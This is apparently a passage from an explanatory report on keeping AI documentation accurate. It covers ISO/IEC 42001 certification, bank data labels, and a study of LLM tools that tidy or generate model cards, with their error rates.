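Voluntary certification already has a regular audit cycle. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses. A certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year during that period, and renewal requires a full audit. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic had both obtained certificates by January 2025.

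The certificate covers the company's procedures, not the accuracy of a particular model. The hospital's vendor could keep its certificate through the retraining in May and the new instructions in June if it followed its own rules for making and recording such changes. If those rules required it to tell customers, an auditor could check whether it had done so. The hospital should therefore ask to see the procedures as well as the certificate.

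American banks are trying a label for data. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in March that an industry body, the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, had worked with the bank PNC on a "data nutrition label", a structured way to evaluate the quality of data for AI systems. By September the label was "starting to take off", according to *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?* (Crosman, 2026). It is unclear from that phrase how many banks use it.

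Unlike a model card, a data label describing the loans in a dataset on 1 March stays accurate however often someone retrains the model. But the label becomes misleading if the supplier adds records without updating it, or if the bank starts lending to people unlike those in the data. Banks are well placed to make suppliers keep their labels current, because they can refuse to renew a contract until they receive an updated label.

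### Letting software write the updates

Developers tend to put off updating model cards, so researchers have tried giving some of the work to language models. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tests two tools on 48 Hugging Face models. MCTidy rearranges an existing card under standard headings, and MCGenie writes a new card from the model's files and any research paper about it.

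MCTidy made few mistakes. The researchers split each original card into separate facts, typically 69, and looked for each one in the new version. The median card lost 4.5% of its facts, or about three. Only 1.9% of sections contained anything in the wrong place, and invented statements were rare. A tool like this could make it much easier to find the same fact on different cards, but it would also copy any outdated figures.

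Writing a card from scratch was harder. MCGenie's text was close in meaning to the original cards, with an average similarity of about 0.9, where 1 would be identical. But only 26 of the 48 cards (54%) were entirely correct. The other 22 typically had one inaccurate section, usually because the tool had speculated or cited a source that did not support the statement. Similarity was lower in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations, which a cautious buyer often needs most.

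Similarity scores can also hide serious mistakes. A card that gave the accuracy for group B as 67% instead of 76% would be worded almost identically to the correct one. The researchers' separate fact check is therefore the better guide. By that measure, a company that generated 1,000 cards could expect about 460 to contain an error, and it would not know which ones.

Results for ordinary models might be worse. Toma and colleagues started with 944,178 models, kept the 1,000 most popular and selected only those with long, original cards in English. MCGenie depended heavily on research papers, which many small models don't have. But MCTidy used a Gemini model from early 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

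Even a perfect writing tool could not keep the hospital's card accurate, because nobody can learn a retrained model's accuracy for group B from its files; someone has to test it. If the vendor had run MCGenie in May without new test results, the tool could at best have left the field empty and at worst have repeated the January figures under a new date. A simpler program might help more by comparing the model's current fingerprint with the one on the card and, if they differed, marking every test result as out of date until the vendor reran the tests.
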